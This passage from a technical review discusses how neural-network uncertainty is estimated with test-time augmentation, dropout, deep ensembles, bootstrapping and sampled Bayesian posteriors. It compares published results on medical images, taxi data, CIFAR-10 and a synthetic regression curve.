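Gruber and Buettner apply the Bregman Information version of the law of total variance to a prediction that depends on both the training set and a random transformation of the input. Averaging over many transformations removes the variance due to the transformation and leaves the variance due to the training set. If the transformation contributes 3 and the training set contributes 9, averaging the predictions for ten independently transformed copies reduces the total from 12 to 9 + 3/10 = 9.3.

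The spread across copies estimates the 3 but not the 9. It also doesn't measure the seed variance, because every copy passes through the same network. Deploying the average therefore removes most of the variability that the spread measures, but leaves the 9 and the seed variance unchanged.

Gruber and Buettner also proved that averaging the logits of more transformed copies lowers the expected loss, provided the transformations change the predictions. This guarantee compares the average with one randomly transformed copy, so the average may still do worse than the original image. Kimura and Bondell trained a small network on 50 handwritten digits. It correctly classified 62.1 per cent of unaltered test digits and 47.3 per cent of the same digits rotated by 20 degrees. Averaging the predictions for the original and the rotated copy gave 60.2 per cent, slightly worse than using the original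 alone.

### The first uncertainty studies

Researchers first used test-time augmentation to improve accuracy, for example in classifying skin lesions and finding nodules in the lungs. In 2018 Ayhan and Berens used it to estimate uncertainty in the classification of retinal photographs, and called the result aleatoric. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, extended the idea to segmentation and gave it a mathematical basis. They modelled a scan as

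observed image = transformation(underlying image) + noise

The transformation represents, for example, the position of the patient. The true transformation and noise are unknown, so Wang and colleagues drew both at random from assumed distributions. They subtracted the noise, reversed the transformation, ran the network on the result and transformed the output back. After repeating this N times, they gave each pixel its most frequent label and used the entropy of the label frequencies as the pixel's uncertainty. If 15 of 20 runs label a pixel as brain, the entropy is 0.56 nats.

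This entropy measures only disagreement about the final label. If all 20 runs give a pixel a 0.6 probability of being brain, they all produce the same label and the entropy is zero, whereas the entropy of the averaged probability would be 0.67.

Their first dataset consisted of MRI scans of 60 fetuses. They trained three network designs on 2,640 slices from 40 cases and tested them on 1,180 slices from 16 others. Fetuses can lie at any angle, so the augmentations included rotations through the full circle, along with random flips, scale changes of up to 20 per cent and a little noise. The second dataset contained brain scans from 285 tumour studies, 50 of which were used for testing. In the main experiments, they trained the networks with both dropout and the same augmentations, so one trained network could be used for both methods. The dropout rate was 0.5, and each method used 20 predictions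 per fetal image and 40 per tumour scan.

On the fetal scans, dropout left the accuracy close to that of a single prediction, while augmentation kept improving it up to about 20 runs. Augmentation was also more accurate than dropout on the tumour scans. Adding dropout to augmentation made no significant difference on either dataset.

Dropout's uncertainty appeared mostly along the edges of the outlined region. In several examples it was low across a whole area that the network had labelled wrongly, while the predictions from the augmented copies differed there. Across the test images, the error rate rose steeply even at low dropout uncertainty, so dropout produced more confident mistakes than augmentation did. Wang and colleagues also measured how much the volume of the outlined structure varied between runs, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This variation followed the segmentation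 error more closely with augmentation than with dropout.

These results show that the spread across augmented copies can help find errors. They do not establish that the spread is aleatoric, since a region the model labels incorrectly is the model's mistake.

### Aleatoric, epistemic or neither

The spread is arguably aleatoric, because the weights stay fixed while the image varies, and the observed image is only one of many that the scanner could have produced. *Informative and Reliable Tract Segmentation for Preoperative Planning*, a paper on segmenting nerve pathways in the brain, adopts this reading. It also argues that augmentation is more practical than learning the noise through a second network output, because augmentation requires no retraining and the second output can make training unstable.

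Bhat, Pluim and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of uncertainty estimation techniques on false-positive reduction in liver lesion detection*, reach the same label through the entropy formulas. They use the standard split but count disagreement as epistemic only when it comes from different weights, so with one set of weights the epistemic part is zero by definition. If two copies of an image receive probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, all of the entropy of their average, 0.693, counts as aleatoric. Treating the copies as ensemble members would make 0.49 of it epistemic, even though the predictions are the same.

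A stronger objection to the aleatoric reading comes from the model of Wang and colleagues. In classification they assume that the transformation and noise do not change the correct label, and in segmentation that the correct outline moves with the image. A network that had fully learned this would show no spread, but aleatoric uncertainty would remain, for example where the scan does not contain enough detail to show the edge of a tumour. More training examples at different angles, or a network design that treats all angles alike, could also reduce the spread. The aleatoric reading is more plausible for added noise, because sensor noise can hide information that no amount of training would recover.

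The spread is partly epistemic, since better training can reduce it. Gruber and Buettner use it as a stand-in for model variance when they flag corrupted photographs. But it covers only what the network has failed to learn about the chosen transformations. Maganti says the method probes sensitivity to changes that should not matter, separately from uncertainty about the weights. This description fits the evidence better than either standard label, and it explains how the score can help find mistakes without estimating the data variance or the seed variance.

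### Comparisons on medical images

*Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) reports that deep ensembles and test-time augmentation have often improved uncertainty estimates but require more computation. Maganti's results support the claim of better estimates for augmentation, but show that the amount of computation depends on how many predictions each method needs. The task was to outline blood vessels in retinal photographs, using a standard set of 20 images for training and validation and 20 for testing. Augmentation used six flips and rotations, dropout used 30 passes, and the deep ensemble used five networks.

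The main score was the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Augmentation scored 0.881, the ensemble 0.833 and dropout 0.722. Augmentation took about a third as long as dropout. When the most uncertain quarter of each image's pixels went to a human reviewer, the error rate among the remaining pixels fell from 6.4 to 1.3 per cent with augmentation, and from 6.6 to 3.8 per cent with dropout.

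The true gap may be much smaller. In a separate test that varied the number of passes, Maganti gives dropout a score of 0.838 with the same 30 passes. The segmentation was also more accurate in that test, so the two scores probably come from different trained networks. Augmentation ranked ahead of dropout in all five rounds of cross-validation, which supports the direction of the result more than its size.

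The two methods also measured uncertainty differently, using variance for augmentation and mutual information for dropout. For the same variance, mutual information is higher when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1, whereas errors are more likely near 0.5. Maganti tried multiplying each score by a factor that favours pixels near 0.5. Deferring 10.9 per cent of the pixels then cut the error rate by 48.8 per cent for dropout, while deferring 12.1 per cent cut it by 55.1 per cent for augmentation. Much of dropout's disadvantage therefore seems to come from how its passes were scored. The dropout layer was also near the end of the network, so the passes could vary only the last step.

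Maganti warns that neither method can catch a thin vessel that the network confidently labels as background. *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation* tested common uncertainty methods and found that the uncertainty of single voxels (three-dimensional pixels) did not reliably locate errors, which is another reason for caution about reviewing individual pixels. Combining the values over a whole patient, however, could identify failed segmentations.

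Maganti mistakenly cites Mehrtash and colleagues as having found that augmentation tracks errors better than dropout in brain tumours. Their study did not test augmentation. *Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation* (Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues, 2019) compared dropout with ensembles of 50 networks on scans of the brain, heart and prostate. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, for networks trained on the usual classification loss, was as follows, in percentage points.

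| Organ | Single network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 8.1 | 13.4 | 3.3 |
| Heart | 5.8 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Prostate | 8.1 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

The ensemble was best calibrated on all three organs and dropout worsened calibration on the brain, but these results are evidence only about those two methods.

Bhat and colleagues included test-time augmentation, along with dropout and an ensemble, in a study of liver tumours. They used CT scans from 118 patients, with 18 for testing, and MRI scans from 71, with 16 for testing. Augmentation used ten rotations of up to 45 degrees, the same range as in training. Dropout used ten passes, and the ensemble had five networks. The networks produced many false detections, so the researchers trained a second classifier to remove them. One version used features of the uncertainty map, and another used only the shape of the detected region.

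The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of tumours found. Higher is better. The uncertainty columns use the entropy of the averaged prediction.

| Method | CT, no filter | CT, uncertainty | CT, shape | MRI, no filter | MRI, uncertainty | MRI, shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 0.438 | 0.612 | 0.587 | 0.365 | 0.608 | 0.609 |
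| Augmentation | 0.451 | 0.592 | 0.603 | 0.421 | 0.624 | 0.642 |
| Dropout | 0.491 | 0.632 | 0.637 | 0.390 | 0.548 | 0.615 |
| Dropout + augmentation | 0.433 | 0.604 | 0.646 | 0.327 | 0.605 | 0.611 |
| Ensemble | 0.518 | 0.659 | 0.646 | 0.509 | 0.632 | 0.673 |
| Ensemble + augmentation | 0.514 | 0.674 | 0.659 | 0.551 | 0.625 | 0.724 |

Before filtering, augmentation improved on a single prediction, slightly on CT and more on MRI, but the ensemble did better on both. Filtering helped every method, but shape alone worked at least as well as uncertainty in all six MRI comparisons and in three of the six on CT. On CT, the entropy of a single prediction was more useful than the entropy from ten rotated copies. Bhat and colleagues concluded that the choice of uncertainty method contributed little to removing false detections.

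On both datasets, combining dropout with augmentation gave a lower unfiltered score than either method alone. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, a systematic review, reports that this combination can improve results and that augmentation can improve calibration. Wang and colleagues found no significant gain from combining the two methods, so the benefit appears to depend on the task.

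### Choosing and weighting the transformations

The user has to choose the transformations, and testing each one separately can be misleading. In Kimura and Bondell's experiment with 50 training digits, rotations by 20 degrees in either direction gave the worst accuracy when used alone. But averaging the predictions for the original, both rotations and a noisy copy gave 63.6 per cent accuracy, the highest of any combination. Replacing the two rotations with a copy blended with another image gave 62.0 per cent. As with ensembles, a weak member can help if its errors differ from the others'. The differences are small compared with the variation between the ten trials, which had standard deviations of about 2 to 5 percentage points.

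Researchers can learn the weight of each copy from labelled examples instead of weighting all copies equally. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020), Shanmugam and colleagues leave the trained classifier unchanged and learn how to combine its predictions. One version of their method learns a non-negative weight for each transformation. The other learns a weight for each pair of transformation and class, because augmentation helps some classes and not others. Among photographs of flowers, for example, it helped with primulas but not sword lilies. With 10 transformations and 100 classes, the second version has 1,000 weights to learn instead of 10, so it needs more labelled examples.

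In 2020, Kim and colleagues trained a second model to predict the loss that each transformation would cause on a given image, and kept only the transformations with the lowest predicted loss. Kimura and Bondell use variational inference to learn a weight for each kind of transformation, treating its predictions as one component of a mixture of normal distributions. They tested this on networks trained with unreliable labels, using six transformations that blend the test image with a training image. The learned weights raised accuracy from 90.9 to 92.9 per cent on small photographs and from 78.3 to 79.8 per cent on pictures of food. The average error in estimating people's ages from their faces fell from 7.4 to 6.4 years.

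*Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (2026) adapts learned weights for hospitals that can see a commercial model's outputs but cannot retrain it. Its method, DualTTA, learns a weight for each transformation and blends the weighted average with the prediction for the original image. It usually limits the blend so that the predicted class stays the same. If the original prediction for a disease is 0.6 and the weighted average is 0.3, the average can make up at most a third of the blend, which lowers the result to 0.5. The method drops this limit when the weighted average is much more confident than the original prediction, so it can correct some of the model's errors.

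All these methods choose weights to improve the final prediction, which can make the spread less useful as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the network gives the original image a probability of 0.9 and a rotated copy 0.5. With equal weights, the variance is 0.04. If training gives the original a weight of 0.9, the weighted variance falls to 0.014, and with a weight of 1 it falls to zero, although the network is just as sensitive to rotation as before.

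## Compared with networks trained on fresh data

When researchers control the source of the data, they can train many networks, each on a fresh training set, and measure how much the networks' predictions vary. They then give each method a single training set and compare the spread it produces with the measured one.

Jiménez and colleagues call the distribution of predictions from full retraining the reference distribution. They prefer it to the usual tests, such as recognising out-of-distribution inputs, because a method can pass those for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty. For example, a good estimate of the noise also helps decide which predictions to withhold. By the law of total variance, the reference variance is exactly the sum of a part due to the random seed and a part due to the training data. Comparing a method with the reference can therefore also show which part the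 method misses.

### How much of the variance each method finds

The first test used an artificial problem with one input x between 0 and 1 and the outcome

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise with variance x⁴

This is the curve on which a deep ensemble's noise estimate included its own errors. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each, all with four hidden layers of 100 units. They repeated this with training sets of different sizes. They tested methods including deep ensembles, bootstrapped ensembles and dropout at a rate of 0.2.

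The second test used records of New York taxi trips. The task was to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration from 14 inputs. The researchers could not draw new trips from the source, but the dataset was large enough to split, so they cut 1,206,737 trips into 100 separate parts of 12,067 and trained five networks on each part, 500 in all. The methods under test also learned from only 1 per cent of the trips.

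The table gives the average variance over the test inputs, with each method's share of the reference variance in brackets.

| Training data | Reference | Deep ensemble | Bootstrap | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 100 examples | 0.041 | 0.007 (17%) | 0.006 (15%) | 0.009 (22%) |
| Artificial, 500 examples | 0.013 | 0.004 (31%) | 0.003 (23%) | 0.008 (62%) |
| Taxi trips | 0.0129 | 0.0083 (64%) | 0.0082 (64%) | 0.0106 (82%) |

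All three methods underestimated the variability every time. The percentages for the artificial problem are rough, because the estimates have only one significant digit and the results varied a lot. For example, the deep ensemble's estimate of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 0.011.

Dropout comes closest, but probably not because it tracks the variability well. Between 100 and 500 examples, the true variance fell by about two thirds, while dropout's estimate fell only from 0.009 to 0.008. Osband objected to this behaviour. The estimate became a larger share of the true variance only because the true variance fell. Dropout's 82 per cent share on the taxi data also depends on the chosen dropout rate.

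The bootstrap result is more surprising. Bootstrapped members differ in both their data and their seeds, so they should vary more than the members of a deep ensemble, yet they varied about as much or slightly less. Each member saw a sample of only 60 per cent of the training data. For a smooth statistic and a large dataset, a sample of that size would give about two thirds of the correct data variance if drawn without repeats, and about five thirds if drawn with them, so sample size alone doesn't explain the sevenfold gap at 100 examples. The smaller sample may also have meant fewer training steps per pass through the data, which would leave the members smoother and more alike.

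For deep ensembles, the taxi data fit the theory fairly well. Seed variance made up 0.0096 of the reference variance, about three quarters of the total, and the ensemble's estimate was 0.0083. The estimate fell short of the total by 0.0046, of which 0.0033 was data variance that the ensemble could not detect. It was below the reference for most test trips (Jiménez and colleagues give both 70 and 80 per cent).

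On the artificial problem, the missing variance from the data cannot fully explain the deep ensemble's low estimate. The seed part was larger than the data part at almost every input there too, so at 100 examples it was probably more than 0.02, about three times the deep ensemble's estimate. Some of this difference may come from training, since the reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data and the ensembles trained for 50, 250 or 500.

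### Errors that pass for noise

A method that matched the reference variance would still miss the bias. Part of the bias would also be counted as noise, because the variance a network learns includes the squared error of its learned mean. At x = 0.2 in the artificial problem, the true curve is at −0.91 and the noise variance is 0.0016. A network that smooths over this dip and predicts −0.41 would learn a variance of about 0.25 + 0.0016, more than 99 per cent of which would be the network's own error. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that this happens because the observations lie roughly symmetrically around the smoothed curve, as noisy observations would. Some researchers train the mean for a while before the variance, which can improve the mean, but any remaining error still counts as noise.

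The bias was large compared with the reported uncertainty. With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's predictions were off by 0.147 on average, so their mean squared error around the true curve was at least 0.022 (0.147²), about three times the ensemble's epistemic variance of 0.007. With 500 examples, the average error was still 0.100, so the mean squared error was at least 0.010, while the epistemic variance had fallen to 0.004. The variance of the reference distribution also shrank with more data on the left of the curve, where the predictions remained clearly wrong.

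Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data. Checking for bias is sound advice, but treating the estimates as lower bounds is not safe for every method. They write that all the methods they evaluated fell below the reference, but three of their averages at 100 examples were above it. Variational inference gave 0.079, and two other Bayesian methods gave 2.131 and 4.211, about 50 and 100 times the true value of 0.041. They attribute the high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the curve.

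### A comparison in classification

Gruber and Buettner ran a similar test with Bregman Information on small artificial classification problems. They drew 64 training sets of 300 examples, trained a network with one hidden layer on each, and treated the resulting Bregman Information as the true value. They then estimated it from a single training set using bootstrapping, a deep ensemble of 64 networks, and 5,000 dropout passes.

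They concluded that bootstrapping and deep ensembles can serve as practical approximations. They published the comparison only as maps of the input space, so it can support claims about where the variability is high but not about whether its estimated size is right. Their ensembles of 64 networks were also much larger than the usual five or ten. None of these fresh-data comparisons included test-time augmentation.

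Unexpectedly, the true variability was lowest near the class boundary where there were training examples of both classes, and highest where the boundary continued into regions without data. Gruber and Buettner suspect that training needs examples of both classes to pin down the scores, and that where only one class occurs, nothing in the data determines how far the network pushes them. For these networks, an input near the boundary could therefore be ambiguous even when retrained networks agreed on it.

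### Whether the seed variance is most of it

Jain and Bates use a theorem about the bootstrap to reach a more favourable view of deep ensembles. They prove that a bootstrap estimate of the mutual information under the exact posterior is asymptotically correct, meaning that the ratio of the estimate to the exact value tends to 1 as the dataset grows.

The proof has three steps:

- When the predicted probabilities vary only a little, mutual information is approximately half the sum, over classes, of each probability's variance divided by its mean.
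- With enough data, the posterior over the parameters approaches a normal distribution, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples.
- Refitting the model to bootstrap samples produces a normal distribution with the same variance.

The two mutual informations therefore have the same leading term. In the earlier example of rain on 30 of 100 days, the variance of about 0.0021 makes both equal to 0.0021/(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.005 nats. With 200 days, both would be half as large. Jain and Bates also compared the two on a logistic regression with one input, using 100 posterior samples and 100 bootstrap fits, and found that they agreed very closely.

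The theorem has twelve conditions, including that the model can represent the truth, that only one setting of its parameters does so, and that every fit reaches the best parameters almost exactly. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two of these can seem doubtful for deep networks, where many settings of the weights give the same function.

They then split the bootstrap estimate for real networks into a part from resampling the data and a part from the seeds. For each task, they trained an ordinary deep ensemble, used Rubin's method to make as many reweighted versions of the dataset as the ensemble had members, and trained another ensemble of the same size on each version. With ten members, this takes 110 networks.

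The four tasks used CIFAR-10, ImageNet at reduced resolution, 900 photographs of skin lesions, and 120,000 news articles. The ensembles had ten members, except on ImageNet, where they had four. The first two columns of the table are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs, so they compare typical sizes. The last column is the rank correlation between the deep ensemble's mutual information and the seed part.

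| Task | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seeds contributed about 65 to 83 per cent of the estimate. A deep ensemble on the full dataset captured most of that contribution, or 54 to 78 per cent of the whole estimate. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger part of an asymptotically correct estimate.

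The theorem gives that conclusion less support than it seems to. It assumes that every fit reaches essentially the same best parameters, so under its conditions almost all the variability comes from resampling, and a deep ensemble would have almost no spread however uncertain the posterior was. In the experiments, most of the variability comes from the seed, so the networks are far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. The measurements are still valid, but the proof does not show that the seed part approximates the Bayesian quantity.

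The measured ratios also contain two errors, one that raises them and one that lowers them. The first occurs because the average of ten networks retains a tenth of the seed variance, which is counted as resampling variance. When the spread is small, this adds about 0.1 to the true ratio with ten members and 0.25 with four. Subtracting it would lower the ratios to roughly 0.11, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.32, so the seeds would account for an even larger share of the variance.

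The other error comes from using reweighted data in place of fresh data. A network that can fit all its training examples closely fits the same examples whatever their weights, so reweighting may change it less than a new dataset would. The bootstrap fell short in tests by Jiménez and colleagues, which supports this concern, although they used subsamples instead of random weights.

### Do the two papers disagree?

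The two papers' measurements mostly agree, although one paper calls the usual estimates fundamentally incomplete and the other explains why they succeed. On the taxi data, the seeds accounted for 74 per cent of the variance, and a deep ensemble captured 64 per cent of the total. Both figures fall within the ranges that Jain and Bates found for classification, and they describe the earlier findings as similar to theirs. The clear exception is the artificial curve, where the deep ensemble captured only 17 to 31 per cent.

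The seeds do not always contribute more variance than the data. In the protein experiment by Sluijterman and colleagues, the data contributed more below 5,000 examples. But a small dataset is not enough to make the data contribute more, since the seeds still contributed more on the artificial curve with at most 500 examples.

Whether 64 per cent is good enough depends on the use. For ranking inputs, the size of the spread doesn't matter as long as the order is right. Jiménez and colleagues found a strong correlation between the seed and data parts across the inputs of the artificial problem, so inputs where changing the seed causes more disagreement tend to be those where changing the dataset would too. This may explain why deep ensembles can be useful for ranking even though they measure only one of the two parts.

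The size of the estimate matters for an interval, because an interval's width is proportional to the standard deviation. For the taxi predictions, the estimate was 64 per cent of the variance, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so an interval would be about 20 per cent too narrow. For the artificial curve, where the estimate was 17 per cent of the variance, it would be almost 60 per cent too narrow.

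These figures apply to someone who deploys a single network. For someone who deploys the average of ten, the variance on the taxi data would be only

0.0033 + 0.0096/10 = 0.0043

The ensemble's reported spread of 0.0083 is almost twice that. Most of the remaining variance comes from the training data, which the members' disagreement doesn't measure. As seeds account for more of the total variance, a deep ensemble's spread better describes how much a single network varies, but it reflects less of the variability in the ensemble's average, which is the prediction people usually use.

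Jain and Bates suggest that when random seeds cause most of the variance, a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. This is true of the variance at a fixed dataset size, but extra data can reduce more than the variance from resampling the data. In the artificial problem, going from 100 to 500 examples also reduced the seed variance and the bias, and adding ensemble members would not have reduced the bias.

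### Removing the seed variance with a second network

Measuring both parts by brute force requires training hundreds of networks. For example, bootstrapping a deep ensemble of five with 50 resamples takes 250 training runs. Huang and colleagues propose a way to remove the seed variance from a prediction with only one extra network.

The extra network starts from the same initial weights as the first and trains on the same inputs, but with artificial targets. The target for each input is the average output of untrained networks, usually zero, at that input. The user subtracts the extra network's prediction from the first network's.

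This works because training a very wide network adds a correction proportional to the gap between the targets and the initial outputs, as in the analysis by He and colleagues. Suppose there is one training input with a target of 10, and each unit of correction there moves the prediction at a test input by 0.7. One seed starts at 2 on the training input and 3 on the test input, so after training it predicts 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6 on the test input. Another starts at 1 on the training input and −1 on the test input, so it predicts −1 + 0.7 × 9 = 5.3.

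| | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the real target, 10 | 3 + 0.7 × (10 − 2) = 8.6 | −1 + 0.7 × (10 − 1) = 5.3 |
| Trained on the target 0 | 3 + 0.7 × (0 − 2) = 1.6 | −1 + 0.7 × (0 − 1) = −1.7 |
| Difference | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The two ordinary predictions differ by 3.3, but after the subtraction both seeds give 7.0, which is what an infinitely large deep ensemble would predict. The extra network's outputs, 1.6 and −1.7, are the deviations that the seeds caused. Repeating the procedure with several seeds would therefore also let us estimate the seed variance.

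Once the variation due to random seeds is removed, any remaining variation between datasets is data variance. Huang and colleagues combine their corrected predictor with resampling methods that need as few as two repetitions. Each repetition requires two networks, so a confidence interval can require as few as four. An interval from two repetitions is wide because they give only one difference from which to estimate the variance. A 95 per cent interval therefore has to multiply the estimated standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96.

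The guarantee holds only if the networks are wide enough for this description to apply and train to completion on the whole dataset at once, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values. The initial weights are then the only source of seed variance. Fort and colleagues found that the order of the data also matters in ordinary training. Subtracting one network from another would not necessarily cancel this effect.

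Jain and Bates tried to estimate the part of the variability that comes from the training data without retraining. They trained one small network on handwritten digits and used influence functions, which approximate how a fitted model's weights would change if some examples counted for more and others for less. They computed the mutual information from 100 approximate bootstrap networks, and it was about a tenth of dropout's estimate. They suspect it was smaller because it left out seed variance. The size of dropout's estimate is not a reliable standard, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from error in the influence functions.

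### A test based on calibration

Fresh data are rarely available, and the bias remains unknown even when they are. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) partly answers the pessimism of Jiménez and colleagues by proposing a test for binary classification that needs only labelled test examples.

Ordinary calibration compares the average prediction with the observed frequency. Epistemic calibration does so separately for every pattern of member predictions. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction is 0.5 on each of 2,000 inputs. On half of them, all members predict 0.5, and on the other half, they are split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. If the event occurs for 30 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second, the ensemble passes the ordinary test because the overall frequency is 50 per cent, but it fails the epistemic test because neither group's frequency matches the average prediction.

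Hoarau shows that this condition can also be written in terms of the spread. Let r be the observed frequency in a group of inputs with the same member predictions. Then

average of (r − member's prediction)² = (r − average prediction)² + variance of the predictions

The left side equals the variance only when the average prediction equals r. So in an epistemically calibrated ensemble, the reported variance equals the members' mean squared distance from the observed frequency. If two members predict 0.2 and 0.6 on each of 1,000 inputs, their variance is 0.04. Their mean squared distance is also 0.04 if the event occurs 400 times, but it is 0.13 if the event occurs 700 times, and the extra 0.09 is miscalibration.

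Hoarau also proves that once an ensemble meets the condition, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average prediction. The spread therefore cannot reveal bias, which agrees with Jiménez and colleagues. Hoarau presents the two results as complementary: bias prevents estimating epistemic uncertainty as a whole, but a model that passes the test can be trusted locally.

This guarantee is local only in a loose sense, because it averages over all the inputs that receive the same member predictions. If the true probability is 0.1 at half of those inputs and 0.9 at the other half, an ensemble whose members predict 0.4 and 0.6 passes the test, although its average prediction is wrong by 0.4 at every input. The test can therefore miss bias as Jiménez and colleagues define it, at each single input.

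The test also does not check whether the spread is as large as retraining would produce. In Hoarau's equation the variance appears on both sides and cancels, leaving only the squared error of the average. Ten identical copies of one calibrated network would pass perfectly with a spread of zero. The test is a useful, stricter check on the averaged prediction, but it cannot show whether ensembles understate their variability.

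Few inputs receive exactly the same set of predictions, so Hoarau clusters inputs with similar predictions. On an artificial problem with 10,000 test examples, about 200 clusters gave a good estimate of the true error. On CIFAR-10 images that another network had compressed, dropout and a variant that switches off single connections were among the best calibrated methods. Dropout could do well here even though it found only 22 per cent of the true variance on the artificial curve, because a method can pass Hoarau's test with almost any spread if its average prediction is right.

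## Compared with a carefully sampled Bayesian posterior

Retraining on fresh data shows how predictions vary across datasets that someone might have collected. The posterior instead describes which settings of the weights remain plausible given the one dataset that exists. With a correct model and plenty of data the two standards tend to agree, but for a large network they can differ. Bayes' rule gives the posterior density at any setting w of the weights:

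posterior(w) = prior(w) × (probability of the training labels under w) / total

The total is the integral of the numerator over all possible settings. We can compute the numerator for one setting by running the network on the training data, but computing the total is infeasible because the integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights. Trying ten values for each of 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations, and image classifiers have far more than 100 weights.

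Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weight settings from the posterior without needing its normalizing constant. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. The program gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in many small steps, and proposes the point it reaches as the next sample. Each step needs the slope of the surface, computed on the whole training set. The steps only approximate the true motion, so the program corrects the error by accepting or rejecting each proposal at random. The acceptance probability depends on a ratio of densities, in which the normalizing constant cancels. If the program runs long enough, its samples follow the posterior.

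### Sixty million passes through the data

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, applied this method to networks of practical size. They first had to decide how long each motion should last. If a single weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α, the particle swings like a mass on a spring, and its position after time t is

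w cos(t/α) + α m sin(t/α)

where w is the starting point and m is the random push. At t = πα/2 the first term is zero, so the new position αm does not depend on the old one. The team used this duration, with the prior's standard deviation as α. For photographs the prior variance was 0.2, which gives a duration of about 0.70. With steps of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 steps, and every step required a full pass through the training data.

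The team used 512 of Google's specialised chips, and one sample still took about an hour. On CIFAR-10 they ran three independent chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. This took more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network and 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50. They used a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also used another network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and small networks for five regression datasets.

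Nobody can prove that such chains have reached the posterior, because all of them may have missed the same region. The usual check compares the variance between chains with the variance within them. The ratio should be close to 1, and it was below 1.1 for 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on the reviews. Some individual weights had very large ratios, so the chains had not fully explored the space of possible weights, although they made similar predictions on most inputs.

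### How close the cheaper methods came

Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's predictions with those of the sampled posterior in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images for which both give the same class the highest probability. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. If one gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total variation for that image is 0.2.

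The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The first row compares one chain with the other two combined, so it indicates the best score to expect. The two stochastic-gradient samplers add noise to ordinary training steps and save networks along the way. They need much less computation than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but are biased, because they use small batches of data and skip the accept-or-reject step.

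| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Simplest stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

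The deep ensemble closed about two thirds of the gap in total variation between a single network and the first row, and variational inference closed a little under half. So the ensemble, which its inventors called non-Bayesian, came closer to the posterior than a standard Bayesian approximation did, as Wilson and Izmailov had argued it would. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble beat the simplest sampler in total variation on CIFAR-10, but it is slightly behind in their own figures.

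This ensemble was ten times the usual size, and both measures compare only the averaged predictions. The results therefore provide good evidence about the ensemble's average but little evidence about whether its spread is the right size.

### Dropout against the same samples

Izmailov and colleagues did not test dropout, but Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) did in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, using the published CIFAR-10 samples. They applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 after every layer of weights and averaged the predictions from 50 passes. They also tested ensembles of dropout networks and ensembles using SWAG, which fits a normal distribution around each trained network. The average confidence in the table, which is the average probability given to the predicted class, is calculated from their accuracy and calibration figures.

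| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5% | 97.0% | 90.6% | 0.172 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 0.144 |
| Dropout | 92.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.132 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 94.1% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 0.116 |
| Ensemble with SWAG | 94.0% | 84.1% | 92.7% | 0.107 |
| Sampled posterior | 90.3% | 83.5% | 100% | 0 |

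Dropout was closer to the sampled posterior than the deep ensemble was in total variation, and about level with it in agreement. This is surprising for a method that uses only one training run. Part of the reason may be that the sampled posterior is underconfident, so a method can move closer to it by making less confident predictions. In the table, total variation falls steadily as average confidence falls towards 83.5 per cent. But low confidence alone is not enough, since a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer had an average confidence of 84.1 per cent and the worst total variation of all the methods, 0.178. Dropout's low total variation is therefore weak evidence that its samples resemble the posterior's.

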